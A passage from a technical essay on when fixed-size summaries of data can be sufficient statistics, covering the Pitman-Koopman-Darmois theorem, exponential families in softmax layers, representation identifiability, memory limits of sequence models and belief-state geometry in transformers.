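A small summary is also sufficient only if the assumed family is right. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) points out that one cannot tell from a sample's mean and variance whether a normal distribution fits it. A learner who knows neither the distribution's centre nor whether it is normal or Cauchy has to keep the whole sorted sample.

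### Packing many numbers into one

A reader raised an objection to counting components in the comments on John Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021). Any list of real numbers can be coded as a single real number, so every sample seems to have a one-component sufficient statistic. For example, alternating the digits of 0.4999 and 0.9999 gives 0.49999999, from which both numbers can be recovered.

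The theorem excludes this code because it is not continuous. If the first number rises by 0.0001, to 0.5000, the code jumps to 0.59090909. But requiring continuity does not exclude every such code. Dudley cites Denny (1964), *A continuous real-valued function on Eⁿ almost everywhere 1-1*, for a continuous function that maps any number of reals to one real and almost never gives two lists the same value. Such a function would be sufficient for every family if one ignored a set of samples with probability zero, so the theorem requires the factorisation to hold for every sample. For one-component statistics, Hipp (1974), *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, instead limits how fast the statistic can change as the sample changes, and again only exponential families qualify.

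The theorem requires a connected region because gaps in the support also make hidden coding possible. Dudley gives a family in which each observation lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter sets the probability of the lower interval, and another sets how steeply the density rises within each interval. The family has order two, yet for two observations the sum alone is sufficient. The sum is below 2 if both observations came from the lower interval, above 4 if both came from the upper one, and in between if one came from each, so it determines the number of observations in each interval as well as their total.

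None of these codes saves storage, since two ten-digit numbers become one twenty-digit number. The number of components is a fair measure of size only when each component has limited precision, as in any real computer. Otherwise, the number of bits is a better measure.

### From independent samples to sparse systems

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extended the theorem to observations that do not share a distribution. Suppose scientists estimate some physical constants from n different experiments, whose results are independent given the constants θ. If a smooth sufficient statistic with D components exists, then

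P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp(f(θ) · Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)) · Π P(xᵢ | θ₀) · Π P(xₑ | θ),

where f and each gᵢ have at most D components. The sum and the first product run over most of the variables. The last product runs over a set of exceptions, xₑ, whose distributions can take any form. There are at most D exceptions.

Exceptions are unavoidable because a summary with D components can store D of the observations. *The Additive Summary Equation*, a companion post, contains the main step of the proof, which considers how the log-likelihood ratios change as each observation changes. These changes span at most D dimensions. At a sample where they span as many dimensions as possible, some set of at most D observations accounts for all of those dimensions. If these observations stay fixed while the others vary, the effects of the others must remain within the same dimensions, because otherwise the changes would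 span more dimensions than the maximum. Adding up the effects gives the sums in the exponent.

If all the observations have the same distribution, any exception can swap places with a non-exception, so every variable has to follow the exponential form, as in the original theorem. Conversely, data of the form above always have a summary with up to 2D components, made up of the sums and the exceptions. Führer reports that Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra had already made part of this generalisation in 1963, when they extended the theorem to observations with different distributions.

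Unlike samples from a single distribution, such mixed data can have summaries that grow slowly. Wentworth's example is estimating some properties of a car from its wheel sizes, axle length, number of gears and so on. A measurement that provides a new kind of information adds a component to the summary, but such measurements become rarer as more are taken.

The most general version of the theorem allows the observations to influence one another, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. The observations are variables in a causal network, where each depends directly on its "parents". A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. If no blanket contains more than k variables, a summary with D components allows fewer than k²D exceptions. For a circuit of simple logic gates, Wentworth takes k to be 6, so a system of a million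 variables with a ten-component summary would have fewer than 360 exceptions. But if one variable interacts with almost all the others, the exceptions can include almost the whole system, and the theorem gives no useful information.

*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) gives a more formal treatment. Lang's proof also covers Markov random fields, where the links between variables have no direction. Some of the proof's regularity conditions still needed clarification.

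### Are most abstractions exponential?

Wentworth inferred from these theorems that "we should expect exponential family forms for most abstractions, in practice". An abstraction here is a small summary of a large system that still supports useful predictions, such as the temperature of a gas. Physical interactions are mostly local, so the causal network is sparse, and the theorem applies if an abstraction is a low-dimensional sufficient statistic.

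Useful summaries are rarely exactly sufficient, which is the weak point of this argument. Suppose we want to estimate the proportion w of men in a population from a sample of heights, and the heights of men and women follow two known bell curves, a(x) and b(x), with equal spread. The density of one height is w·a(x) + (1 − w)·b(x). The likelihood is then a polynomial in w whose roots determine every height in the sample, as with the Cauchy distribution, so no smooth summary of fixed size is sufficient. Yet the average height alone gives a good estimate of w. If the data also included each person's sex, the number of men would be sufficient. Whether the exponential form applies can therefore depend on which variables the data include.

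Wentworth expected the result to extend to approximations, because small violations of the assumptions should produce only small violations of the conclusion. The post gives no bound, and the Cauchy distribution shows that the claim needs a qualification. In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre (the value that makes the sample most probable) loses only about two and a half observations' worth of information, and this loss does not grow with the sample size. The estimate is therefore an excellent one-number summary of the sample, but no small set of functions g₁ to g_k reproduces the Cauchy log-likelihood ratios over a wide range of centres.

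A weaker version of the claim does hold. Close to θ₀,

φ_θ(x) ≈ (θ − θ₀) · s(x),

where s(x) is the derivative of log p(x; θ) with respect to θ at θ₀. The next term in the expansion adds up to almost the same total for every large sample. Over the narrow range of θ that a large sample leaves plausible, the family is therefore nearly exponential, with s in the role of g. But this is true of smooth families in general, so it says little about abstractions in particular.

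If θ has only m possible values and the support is the same for all of them, the family is exponential whatever its densities look like, because the m − 1 log-likelihood ratios against a reference value can serve as the functions g. For a yes-or-no question, a single running total of log-likelihood ratios summarises any number of independent clues. Many everyday concepts, such as whether an animal is a cat, are of this kind, so inferring that they have exponential form is correct but uninformative.

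Another commenter noted that Wentworth's post omits the condition that the support must not depend on θ. Distributions that violate this condition, such as the uniform distribution on [0, θ], can have a sufficient statistic of fixed size without belonging to an exponential family.

Wentworth had also hoped to connect the theorem to redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. This idea is related to natural latents. Jenner and colleagues report that Wentworth's proof of the connection was wrong, and that Wentworth thought the whole statement was 80 per cent likely to be false. They consider it unclear how relevant the generalised theorem is to abstractions.

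### Dependent data and other likelihoods

*KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that the theorem gets its force from the assumption of independence. It starts from Bayesian sufficiency, in which T(D) is sufficient for a proposition A if P(A | D) = P(A | T(D)), where D is the data. A can be any proposition, not just a value of a parameter. The paper also assumes that T ignores the order of the data. One can then write T in terms of the power sums Σx, Σx², Σx³ and so on, which are easy to update. For example, the data 3, 12, 4, 9 have a count of 4, a sum of 28 and a sum of squares of 250. For 15, 4, 8 the figures are 3, 27 and 305. Adding them gives 7, 55 and 555 for all seven numbers, without another look at the data.

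Replacing the data with power sums does not yet compress them, because capturing every function of n unordered numbers takes n power sums, which determine the numbers themselves. The post compresses the data by assuming that only the first m sums matter for A. For independent samples, the theorem limits when this assumption can hold. With independent Cauchy observations and an unknown centre, the assumption is false for every m smaller than n, so ignoring order does not avoid the theorem.

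The second part of the post has a stronger argument, because it constructs families of dependent observations. The density of an exponential family contains the exponential of λ · T(D), where λ is the parameter vector and T(D) is the statistic. The post replaces the exponential with other functions, including power laws. The parameters still interact with the data only through T(D), so T is still sufficient by the factorisation theorem.

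A familiar case shows how much dependence can matter. Draw n values from a standard normal distribution, divide them all by one further normal draw, and add an unknown centre μ. Each resulting observation has a Cauchy distribution, but they all share a random scale. Their joint density is proportional to

(1 + Σ(xᵢ − μ)²)^(−(n + 1)/2),

so the sum and the sum of squares are sufficient. If each observation had its own divisor, the observations would be independent and the smallest exact summary would be the whole sorted sample. Individually, the observations look the same in both cases. An exponential family is still at work in the dependent case, though, because the observations are independent and normal once the shared scale is known.

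The construction also has a drawback for a learner who receives data one at a time, because such a learner needs models for different sample sizes to agree. With a fixed power-law function, ignoring the eleventh observation in a model for eleven generally does not give the model of the same form for ten. This is why the exponent in the example above has to change with n.

The discussion below the post includes an example where the symmetry fails. D is the pixels of an image, A is the proposition that the image contains a cat, and T is the output of AlexNet, an image classifier, without its last stage. Shuffling the pixels destroys the evidence for a cat, so T must depend on their order. The example violates an assumption of the derivation, so it does not refute the derivation, but it shows that the derivation does not cover a single photograph. Nor does the derivation cover text, where word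 order matters. *KPD is a weak obstruction* suggests that images may have other approximate symmetries, such as reflection or a shift in position. These reduce the data much less. Reflection only pairs each image with its mirror image, whereas ignoring the order of ten distinct numbers merges more than three million arrangements. The original theorem does not cover pixels either, since they are not independent draws from one distribution.

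*Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (Gayen and Kumar, 2022) changes what a fixed-size summary has to preserve. It replaces the usual likelihood with two alternatives that statisticians use to make estimates more robust. The distributions that then have a fixed number of sufficient statistics are power-law analogues of the exponential families, including Student distributions, which resemble the normal distribution but have heavier tails. An analyst using one of these alternatives needs only those statistics from the sample. But the sample may contain more information about the parameter, so the statistics need not be sufficient in the sense that the original theorem uses.

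### A small loss makes a large difference

The statistician Persi Diaconis said the theorem suggests a paradox. Statistics is useful because it reduces masses of data to a few numbers, yet the theorem seems to allow this only if nature follows very special laws. *Sufficient statistic paradox* gives two resolutions from Diaconis. The summary can grow with the data, or it can preserve approximately all the information.

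Yamaguchi and Nozawa (2023), in *On statistics which are almost sufficient*, define a form of approximate sufficiency that requires a summary to preserve Fisher information up to a constant factor. Fisher information measures how well data distinguish nearby values of a parameter. The median of a large Cauchy sample meets this standard, since it retains 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the Fisher information about the centre. Keeping only the median loses about 0.15 bits of information about the centre.

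To see how little that is, we can work out how much information the full sample contains. In a smooth family with d parameters, the typical error in estimating each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Each halving of the error is worth one bit, so n observations provide about

(d/2) · log₂ n

bits about the parameters, plus a constant that depends on the family and the prior. A fourfold increase in the sample adds one bit per parameter. With one parameter and a million observations, the formula gives about 10 bits.

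For Cauchy observations whose centre is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 20, the constant is about 1.8 bits.

| Observations | Components in the smallest exact summary | Information about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.1 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11.7 bits |

A short code can hold nearly all of this information. If we divide the range into 16,384 equal cells, recording which cell contains the maximum-likelihood estimate from the million observations takes 14 bits and loses less than a tenth of a bit of information about the centre. The exact summary has a million components because each observation slightly changes the shape of the likelihood function, but almost none of those changes affect what one should believe about θ.

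A learner can get this close without storing the whole sample. It can estimate the centre roughly from the first 10,000 observations, set θ₀ to that estimate, and keep one running total of s(x) for the rest. Dividing the total by the number of observations and by the Fisher information per observation gives the correction to θ₀. This matters for networks that read long sequences with limited memory.

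The saving depends on having few parameters and a smooth family. A thousand parameters and a million observations give roughly 10,000 bits. If the number of parameters grows with the data, the summary may never become small. For the uniform distribution from 0 to θ, the error in estimating θ shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the information grows like log₂ n, twice as fast as in a smooth one-parameter family.

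Approximate summaries are also not unique, unlike exact minimal ones. The median and the maximum-likelihood estimate each retain nearly all the information in a large Cauchy sample, but neither can be computed from the other. Two samples can have the same median and different maximum-likelihood estimates, so two learners whose summaries are almost sufficient for the same target can group the data differently.

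## Exponential families inside networks of fixed width

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem restricts when an exact summary can keep the same number of components as independent observations accumulate. Since a neural network has a fixed number of neurons, the theorem seems to imply that it can summarise data exactly only when the data come from an exponential family, but whether this follows depends on which part of the network counts as the summary. Most language models also have an exponential family in their output layer, where their designers put it.

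### Weights, activations and working memory

The weights summarise the training set, the activation vector at a layer summarises one input, and the working memory summarises the part of a sequence the network has processed so far.

The training set is the closest thing to a statistical sample, but the weights are not a minimal sufficient statistic of it. A minimal sufficient statistic never depends on the order of independent examples, yet stochastic gradient descent generally produces different weights when the same examples arrive in a different order. The loss also measures only how well the network predicts, not whether the weights keep all the information the examples contain about their source.

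For an activation vector, the theorem usually has nothing to say, since the pixels of a photograph are not independent draws from one distribution.

A working memory of fixed size fits the theorem best. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) defines this memory as the smallest set of intermediate values that, together with the current token, determines the network's predictions. In recurrent networks, and in state-space models such as Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, it is a state vector that the network updates at every step. If such a network reads independent draws from a Cauchy distribution, a continuously varying state of 100 numbers cannot be exactly sufficient for the centre after more than 100 draws. It can come very close, however, by keeping a rough estimate of the centre and a running total of the slope of the log-likelihood there.

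A transformer instead stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every past token at every layer. To process a new token, it compares that token with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The three-layer transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained have a width of 128, so they store 768 numbers per token and 384,000 after 500 tokens. The premise of a fixed-size summary therefore holds only for the single vector that the last layer passes to the output.

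### The output layer

Let z be that last vector, with d components, and let the output layer have a vector u_y of d weights for each token y. The usual output function, called softmax, gives token y the probability

p(y | z) = exp(z · u_y) / Σ exp(z · u_y′),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is an exponential family of order at most d. The token is the observation, the components of u_y are the functions g, and z is the parameter. Statisticians call a parameter that enters the exponent directly, as z does, the natural parameter.

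So z is both a statistic of the input and a parameter of the output distribution. If we could draw many next tokens from the same context, the sum of their vectors u_y would be sufficient for z. With a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000, that sum has 768 components, while the token counts have 49,999 independent ones.

The exponential form holds for any weights, including random ones, so finding it in a trained network is not evidence about the world or about abstractions in general. Any family that gives every token a positive probability is exponential anyway, and the softmax layer adds only the limit on the order.

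The layer also makes z minimal in one respect. For any two tokens a and b,

log [p(a | z) / p(b | z)] = z · (u_a − u_b).

If d of these differences between token vectors are linearly independent, the log-ratios determine z, and z contains no information beyond the predicted probabilities. If the network also predicted perfectly, its last vector, z, would then be a minimal sufficient statistic for the next token, without any compression phase. A minimal statistic can still contain a lot of information, because very small differences in probability can encode a great deal, which is how probes could recover details of a scene from a few dozen logits.

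### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, asked which predictions a layer of width d can express. The true log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A table of the products z · u_y has rank at most d. Turning these products into log-probabilities subtracts a single number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. So if the true table has rank above d + 1, the network must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

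A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the problem. Suppose each of three contexts gives a different token a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The table of log-probabilities has rank 3, so a layer of width 1 cannot reproduce it. With width 1, each token's vector is a single number, so one token must lie between the other two or coincide with one of them. For any z, some other token scores at least as high as that one, so its probability never exceeds one half. A layer of width 2 can reproduce the table exactly by placing the token vectors at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and pointing z towards the favoured token's corner with length log 4, or about 1.39.

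If the vectors for 50,000 tokens were spread around a circle, even a width of 2 would be enough to make any one of them the most likely. The bottleneck limits how freely the probabilities can vary together, but any token can still come first.

Yang and colleagues hypothesised that the table for natural language has a high rank, perhaps close to the vocabulary size. They could not prove this because nobody knows the true probabilities, but they argued that the next word depends on context in too many subtle ways for a few hundred dimensions to capture. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. They proposed averaging several softmax distributions. The mixture is generally not in the original exponential family, just as a mixture of two bell curves is generally not a bell curve, and its table can have any rank.

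On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the mixture reduced the perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) of a strong recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. This is a reduction in average log loss of 0.05 nats per word. The result supports the hypothesis, though mixing could help for reasons unrelated to rank. Rank also counts every independent direction equally, however little it affects the predictions, so a table of much lower rank may closely approximate one of very high rank.

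### Same predictions, linearly related representations

Minimal sufficient statistics are unique only up to an invertible map, which may be highly nonlinear. A much stronger result holds for networks with a softmax layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two such networks of the same width give identical probabilities, their final hidden vectors differ only by a linear map.

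The proof takes a few lines. Let one network have vectors z and u, and the other z′ and u′. Identical probabilities mean identical log-ratios, so for any input x and any tokens a and b,

(u_a − u_b) · z(x) = (u′_a − u′_b) · z′(x).

The differences for any d pairs of tokens form the rows of two square matrices, L and L′, which satisfy L z(x) = L′ z′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then z′(x) = L′⁻¹L z(x), and the matrix L′⁻¹L is the same for every input because it depends only on the chosen tokens.

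The diversity condition requires that suitable pairs exist, which takes at least d + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough outputs, with tens of thousands of tokens and widths in the thousands or less. Many image classifiers have too few, such as ResNet50, which passes 2,048 numbers to an output layer with 1,000 classes. At least 1,049 directions in its last representation therefore have no effect on the probabilities, and two such networks could differ arbitrarily in those directions.

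For networks that satisfy the condition, this theorem strengthens the third premise of the argument for shared concepts. A linear probe that reads a feature from one network would also read it from the other after a change of coordinates. But the linearity comes from the softmax layer, and there is no reason to think a person's predictions pass through a layer of the same form and width. The theorem also covers only the last vector and, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, it relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true latent variables behind the data.

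### Nearly the same predictions

Trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations.

Their construction starts with a network in which every token vector has the same length ρ and each input's vector z points closer to one token's vector than to any other. A second network assigns the same token vectors to different tokens, and each cluster of inputs moves with its token, so the clusters have different neighbours in the two networks. As ρ grows, both networks give almost all the probability to the same token for each input, so their outputs converge while their arrangements of z stay different. In a simulation, raising ρ from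 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations exactly, never rose above 0.001.

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not apply here because it relies on the log-ratios of all tokens, including very unlikely ones, whereas the divergence weights each token by its probability. Suppose two networks both give the top token a probability of 0.9999. One gives tokens b and c probabilities of 0.00009 and 0.00001, and the other reverses them. The divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but the log-ratio of b to c is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second.

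Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image networks with two-dimensional representations, trained on CIFAR-10. In one training run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another, between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55, so similar performance does not guarantee similar representations. The pair is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1 nats, which means their predictions were not close. A width of 2 also forces the ten classes into some order around a circle, which wider networks can avoid.

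A different distance does guarantee similar representations. It compares log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the width. The guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only when 2dε is below 1, which at width 768 requires ε to be below 0.00065. Even for the CIFAR-10 pair, with width 2, ε would have to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55.

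Training may still favour similar representations when low loss does not require them. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks on a synthetic task at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per hidden layer. The wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to representations that agree up to a stated error, and reports such near-agreement in off-the-shelf pretrained models. It also finds that independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent axes, can remove the remaining ambiguity except for the order and signs of the axes.

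### Sufficient statistics computed from a context

These results concern what the last vector can express. Other experiments give a network a whole sample as one sequence and test whether it computes the statistics that theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 sequences of 500 numbers. Each sequence came from a normal, Bernoulli (coin-flip) or exponential distribution with its own parameters. Linear probes of the last token's vector recovered the sufficient statistics well. The probes also worked on sequences whose parameters came from a different range than in training, such as normal distributions centred around 5 instead of 1.

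To check for copying, the researchers trained a probe on the vector at the tenth token of the normal sequences. The probe recovered the mean and spread of the first ten numbers accurately and the tenth number exactly, but the other nine only roughly. If the vector had copied all ten numbers, the probe should have recovered each of them accurately. The result shows that this one vector is selective, but it doesn't show that the network has forgotten anything, because the transformer still holds keys and values for all ten tokens.

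The normal sequences also make it hard to decide what counts as minimal. Zhang and colleagues note that the best strategy under their loss is to predict the mean, and they take the recovery of the variance as evidence that the network infers the full sufficient statistic. But if the loss rewards only the mean, the network does not need the variance for its training target. The finding therefore supports the claim that the network learns a statistic sufficient for the parameters, but is evidence against that statistic being minimal for prediction.

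In another task, the network received points scattered uniformly over one of 784 possible rectangles. The extreme coordinates and the number of points summarise such a sample exactly. A probe trained to recover the probability of each rectangle picked the right one 87 per cent of the time after 20 points and 99.5 per cent after 50. When the rectangles were unevenly spaced, which made some of them harder to tell apart, accuracy fell to 66 and 88.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also trained transformers on hidden Markov models, processes that move between unobserved states, and a probe for the probabilities of the next state reached about 91 per cent accuracy. None of these tasks resembles the Cauchy case, so they do not show what a network does when the theorem rules out a small exact summary.

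### Counting transitions in a fixed memory

Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, studied Mamba, whose memory does have a fixed size. Each sequence of zeros and ones came from a new random Markov chain of order k, in which the probability of the next token depends on the last k tokens. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the chance that the next token is 1 is

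(n₁ + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is how often the current context has already had a successor and n₁ is how often that successor was 1.

The network therefore has to count transitions, not just tokens. The sequences 010101 and 000111 contain the same number of ones and both end in 1. For a first-order chain, the probability that the next token is 1 is 1/4 after the first sequence and 3/4 after the second.

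A Mamba network with one layer matched the best estimate closely. Its memory is a table of numbers H, which it updates by the rule

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + x_t b_tᵀ.

The number a_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table is kept. The vectors x_t and b_t depend on the last few tokens, and their product is the new entry. After training, a_t was close to 1 at every step, so old counts were kept almost in full. Each transition added to its own count, and another vector read out only the counts for the current token. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified Mamba can produce exactly the best estimate for chains of order 1.

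The mechanism depends on a component that combines neighbouring tokens before they enter the memory. Without it, a one-layer network failed even with a width of 1,000, because the memory received tokens instead of transitions. The counting also worked on unfamiliar chains when the network had this component. Bondaschi and colleagues trained the network on transition probabilities below one half and tested it on probabilities above one half. Its estimates were off by 0.378 at the first token, 0.098 at the fiftieth and 0.001 at the three-hundredth.

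They also added a special token that had a 1 per cent chance of appearing at each step, after which a new chain began. The trained network set a_t to 0 at this token and to 1 elsewhere, which erased the old counts exactly when they became irrelevant. This is a clear case of the compression that the second premise requires. But erasing the counts directly reduced the loss, because old counts left in the table would have corrupted the new estimates, so the result does not show that training removes information that is useless but harmless.

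The number of counts stays fixed as the sequence grows, but it rises steeply with the order of the chain. There are 2^k contexts, each with its own probability, and the network cannot know which will come up next. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that any recurrent network whose estimates are accurate to within ε needs a memory of at least

2^k (1 − 3ε) log₂(1/ε)

bits, whatever its depth. For an accuracy of 0.01, this is about 6,600 bits at order 10, or 412 numbers of 16 bits each. At order 20 it is more than 420,000 such numbers. A transformer can avoid this cost, because it keeps the past tokens and can count the relevant ones once it knows the context. The construction that Bondaschi and colleagues cite needs three layers and a width that grows only in proportion to k.

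### How memory must grow with text

A small memory can hold nearly all the information in independent observations from a smooth family, because that information grows only logarithmically with their number. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that information grows faster in text. They split passages of length L in two and estimated how much the first part reveals about the second by comparing the probability that a large language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, gave the second part with and without the first. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, this mutual information grew roughly as a power of the length, L^β. Their fits for unequal splits gave β from about 0.6 to 0.83, which they consider likely underestimates because even a very good model misses some long-range dependence.

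If β is 0.7, a passage ten times as long has five times as much information linking its two halves. No summary of fixed size can then remain sufficient for the rest of the text, even approximately in total bits. But the information from the first half per token of the second half falls by about half with each tenfold increase in length. A network with a fixed memory could therefore lose more and more information in total while adding less and less to its average loss per token, so training on the average loss would put little pressure on it to do better.

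Long-range dependence does not always require a large memory. If every token in a sequence is the same, each one determines all the others, however distant, but storing one token is enough to predict the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the information between whole blocks of text rather than between pairs of distant tokens.

The information a network can carry from one block to the next is provably at most proportional to the size of its working memory, plus a small term for the current token. To capture all the information the two blocks share at every length L, the memory must grow at least as fast as L^β. A transformer meets this condition because its memory grows in proportion to L, but a recurrent or state-space model of fixed size fails it once L is large enough.

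Experiments with sequences of up to 4,096 tokens fit this pattern. On synthetic data in which information grows similarly, GPT-2 models, which are transformers, were about equally accurate at all lengths, while small Mamba models got worse as sequences grew. On the old books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted equally well early in a passage, but GPT-2 did better later on. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters predicted less well than a Mamba model with 790 million early in a passage, but caught up towards the end.

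But the lower limit on memory probably does not explain these differences. One of the fitted curves is about 2 · L^0.79 nats, which gives roughly 1,400 nats for 4,096 tokens. In principle, about 130 numbers of 16 bits each could hold that much, and a few hundred could hold several times as much. Mamba's difficulty at this length therefore more likely comes from finding and storing the relevant information than from a lack of room.

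## Summaries of the past in networks trained on sequences

A network that reads a sequence has to keep a summary of what it has read. For independent draws or simple Markov chains, sums and counts are enough, and small networks can learn to compute them. Text and most other sequences depend on their past in more complicated ways. Physicists who study prediction worked out the minimal sufficient summary for the general case, and since 2024 researchers have looked for it inside trained transformers. They have often found it with linear probes, but networks have done worse on tests of whether they treat equivalent pasts alike.

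### Causal states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989 as part of computational mechanics, a theory of how a process's past bears on its future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability. For fair coin flips, all pasts belong to one causal state, because none of them helps predict later flips. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states.

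The causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the whole future, as Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001. It is sufficient because, by definition, it fixes the probabilities of all futures. It is minimal because it can be computed from any other sufficient summary. If such a summary has the same value for two pasts, those pasts must give the same probabilities for the future, since the rest of the past adds nothing once the summary is known. The two pasts therefore share a causal state, so the value of the summary determines the causal state.

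A learner can also update a causal state using only that state and the next symbol, without going back to the past. If two pasts share a causal state and the same symbol follows both, the probability of any future after that symbol is the probability of the symbol followed by that future, divided by the probability of the symbol. Both probabilities are the same for the two pasts, so the lengthened pasts also share a causal state.

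### Belief states and how to update them

Many experiments use hidden Markov models, which emit a symbol at each step as they move between hidden states. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, a list of probabilities for the current hidden state. If η is the belief state, written as a row of numbers, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities that each hidden state emits symbol x and moves to each other state, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

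η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾).

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, which we can call "zero", "one" and "random" after the symbol that comes next. An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of 1/3.

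Suppose the first symbol is 1. The "zero" state could not have produced it. The "one" state always produces a 1, so it contributes 1/3, and the process would now be in "random". The "random" state produces a 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/6, and the process would now be in "zero". Dividing each contribution by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero".

Suppose the next symbol is 0. The "random" state contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and leads to "zero". The "zero" state contributes 1/3 and leads to "one". After dividing by the total, 2/3, the observer gives "zero" and "one" a probability of 1/2 each.

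The belief state is always sufficient for predicting the future, because the past affects the future only through the current hidden state. It is minimal if different beliefs always lead to different predictions. This can fail when a model has redundant hidden states. For example, if two states behave identically, shifting probability from one to the other changes the belief but not the predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore consider beliefs over the states of a minimal model of the process.

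### Pasts that agree about the next symbol

A summary that is sufficient for predicting the next symbol can be coarser than a belief state. In the same process, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next after each of the following three pasts.

| Past | Belief in "zero", "one", "random" | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
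| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The loss at this position does not penalise a network for merging the pasts 10 and 01. But if the next symbol is 0, 10 becomes 100, which is always followed by 1, and 01 becomes 010, which is always followed by 0. A network that had merged the two pasts and kept no other information about them would then have to guess the following symbol.

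If a recurrent network's next-symbol predictions are perfect at every position, its internal state must be sufficient for predicting the whole future, not just the next symbol. The network's later states depend only on its current state and the new symbols, so if two pasts leave it in the same state, it makes the same predictions after every continuation. Multiplying those predictions together gives the same probability for every future after either past.

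The argument does not apply directly to a transformer, which can access its stored vectors for earlier tokens, so the vector at a given position could contain only the information needed to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that a transformer that predicts as well as possible represents the full belief state at each position, spread over its layers.

### A fractal in the residual stream

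Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state favours one symbol but can emit any of them, so an observer never becomes certain of the current state. Predicting the process therefore requires distinguishing infinitely many belief states, although three hidden states are enough to generate it. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new symbol maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating this produces a fractal.

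Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on next-token prediction and recorded its residual stream, the vector that every layer adds its result to at each token position. They used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in this vector to the correct belief state. The predicted fractal appeared in a two-dimensional part of the final residual stream.

Several checks ruled out the possibility that the fitting itself had produced the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression placed everything near the centre of the triangle.

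For Mess3, the probabilities of the next three symbols determine the belief state, so a network that predicts well must have this information in its last layer. The experiment shows that the information is also in linear form, which good prediction does not require. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It is a better test of whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol, because many of the process's 36 belief states have the same next-symbol probabilities.

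In that network, a linear readout from all layers together recovered the belief states, but a readout from the final layer or any other single layer did not. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true beliefs, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The network thus kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token, though the last layer appears to have dropped some of them.

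Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves this second task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. Ordinary training therefore favours the linear form, at least on this task. The experiments used at most five hidden states and three symbols. For natural language, a full belief state would have more components than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could at best contain a compressed version.

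### How attention changes the update

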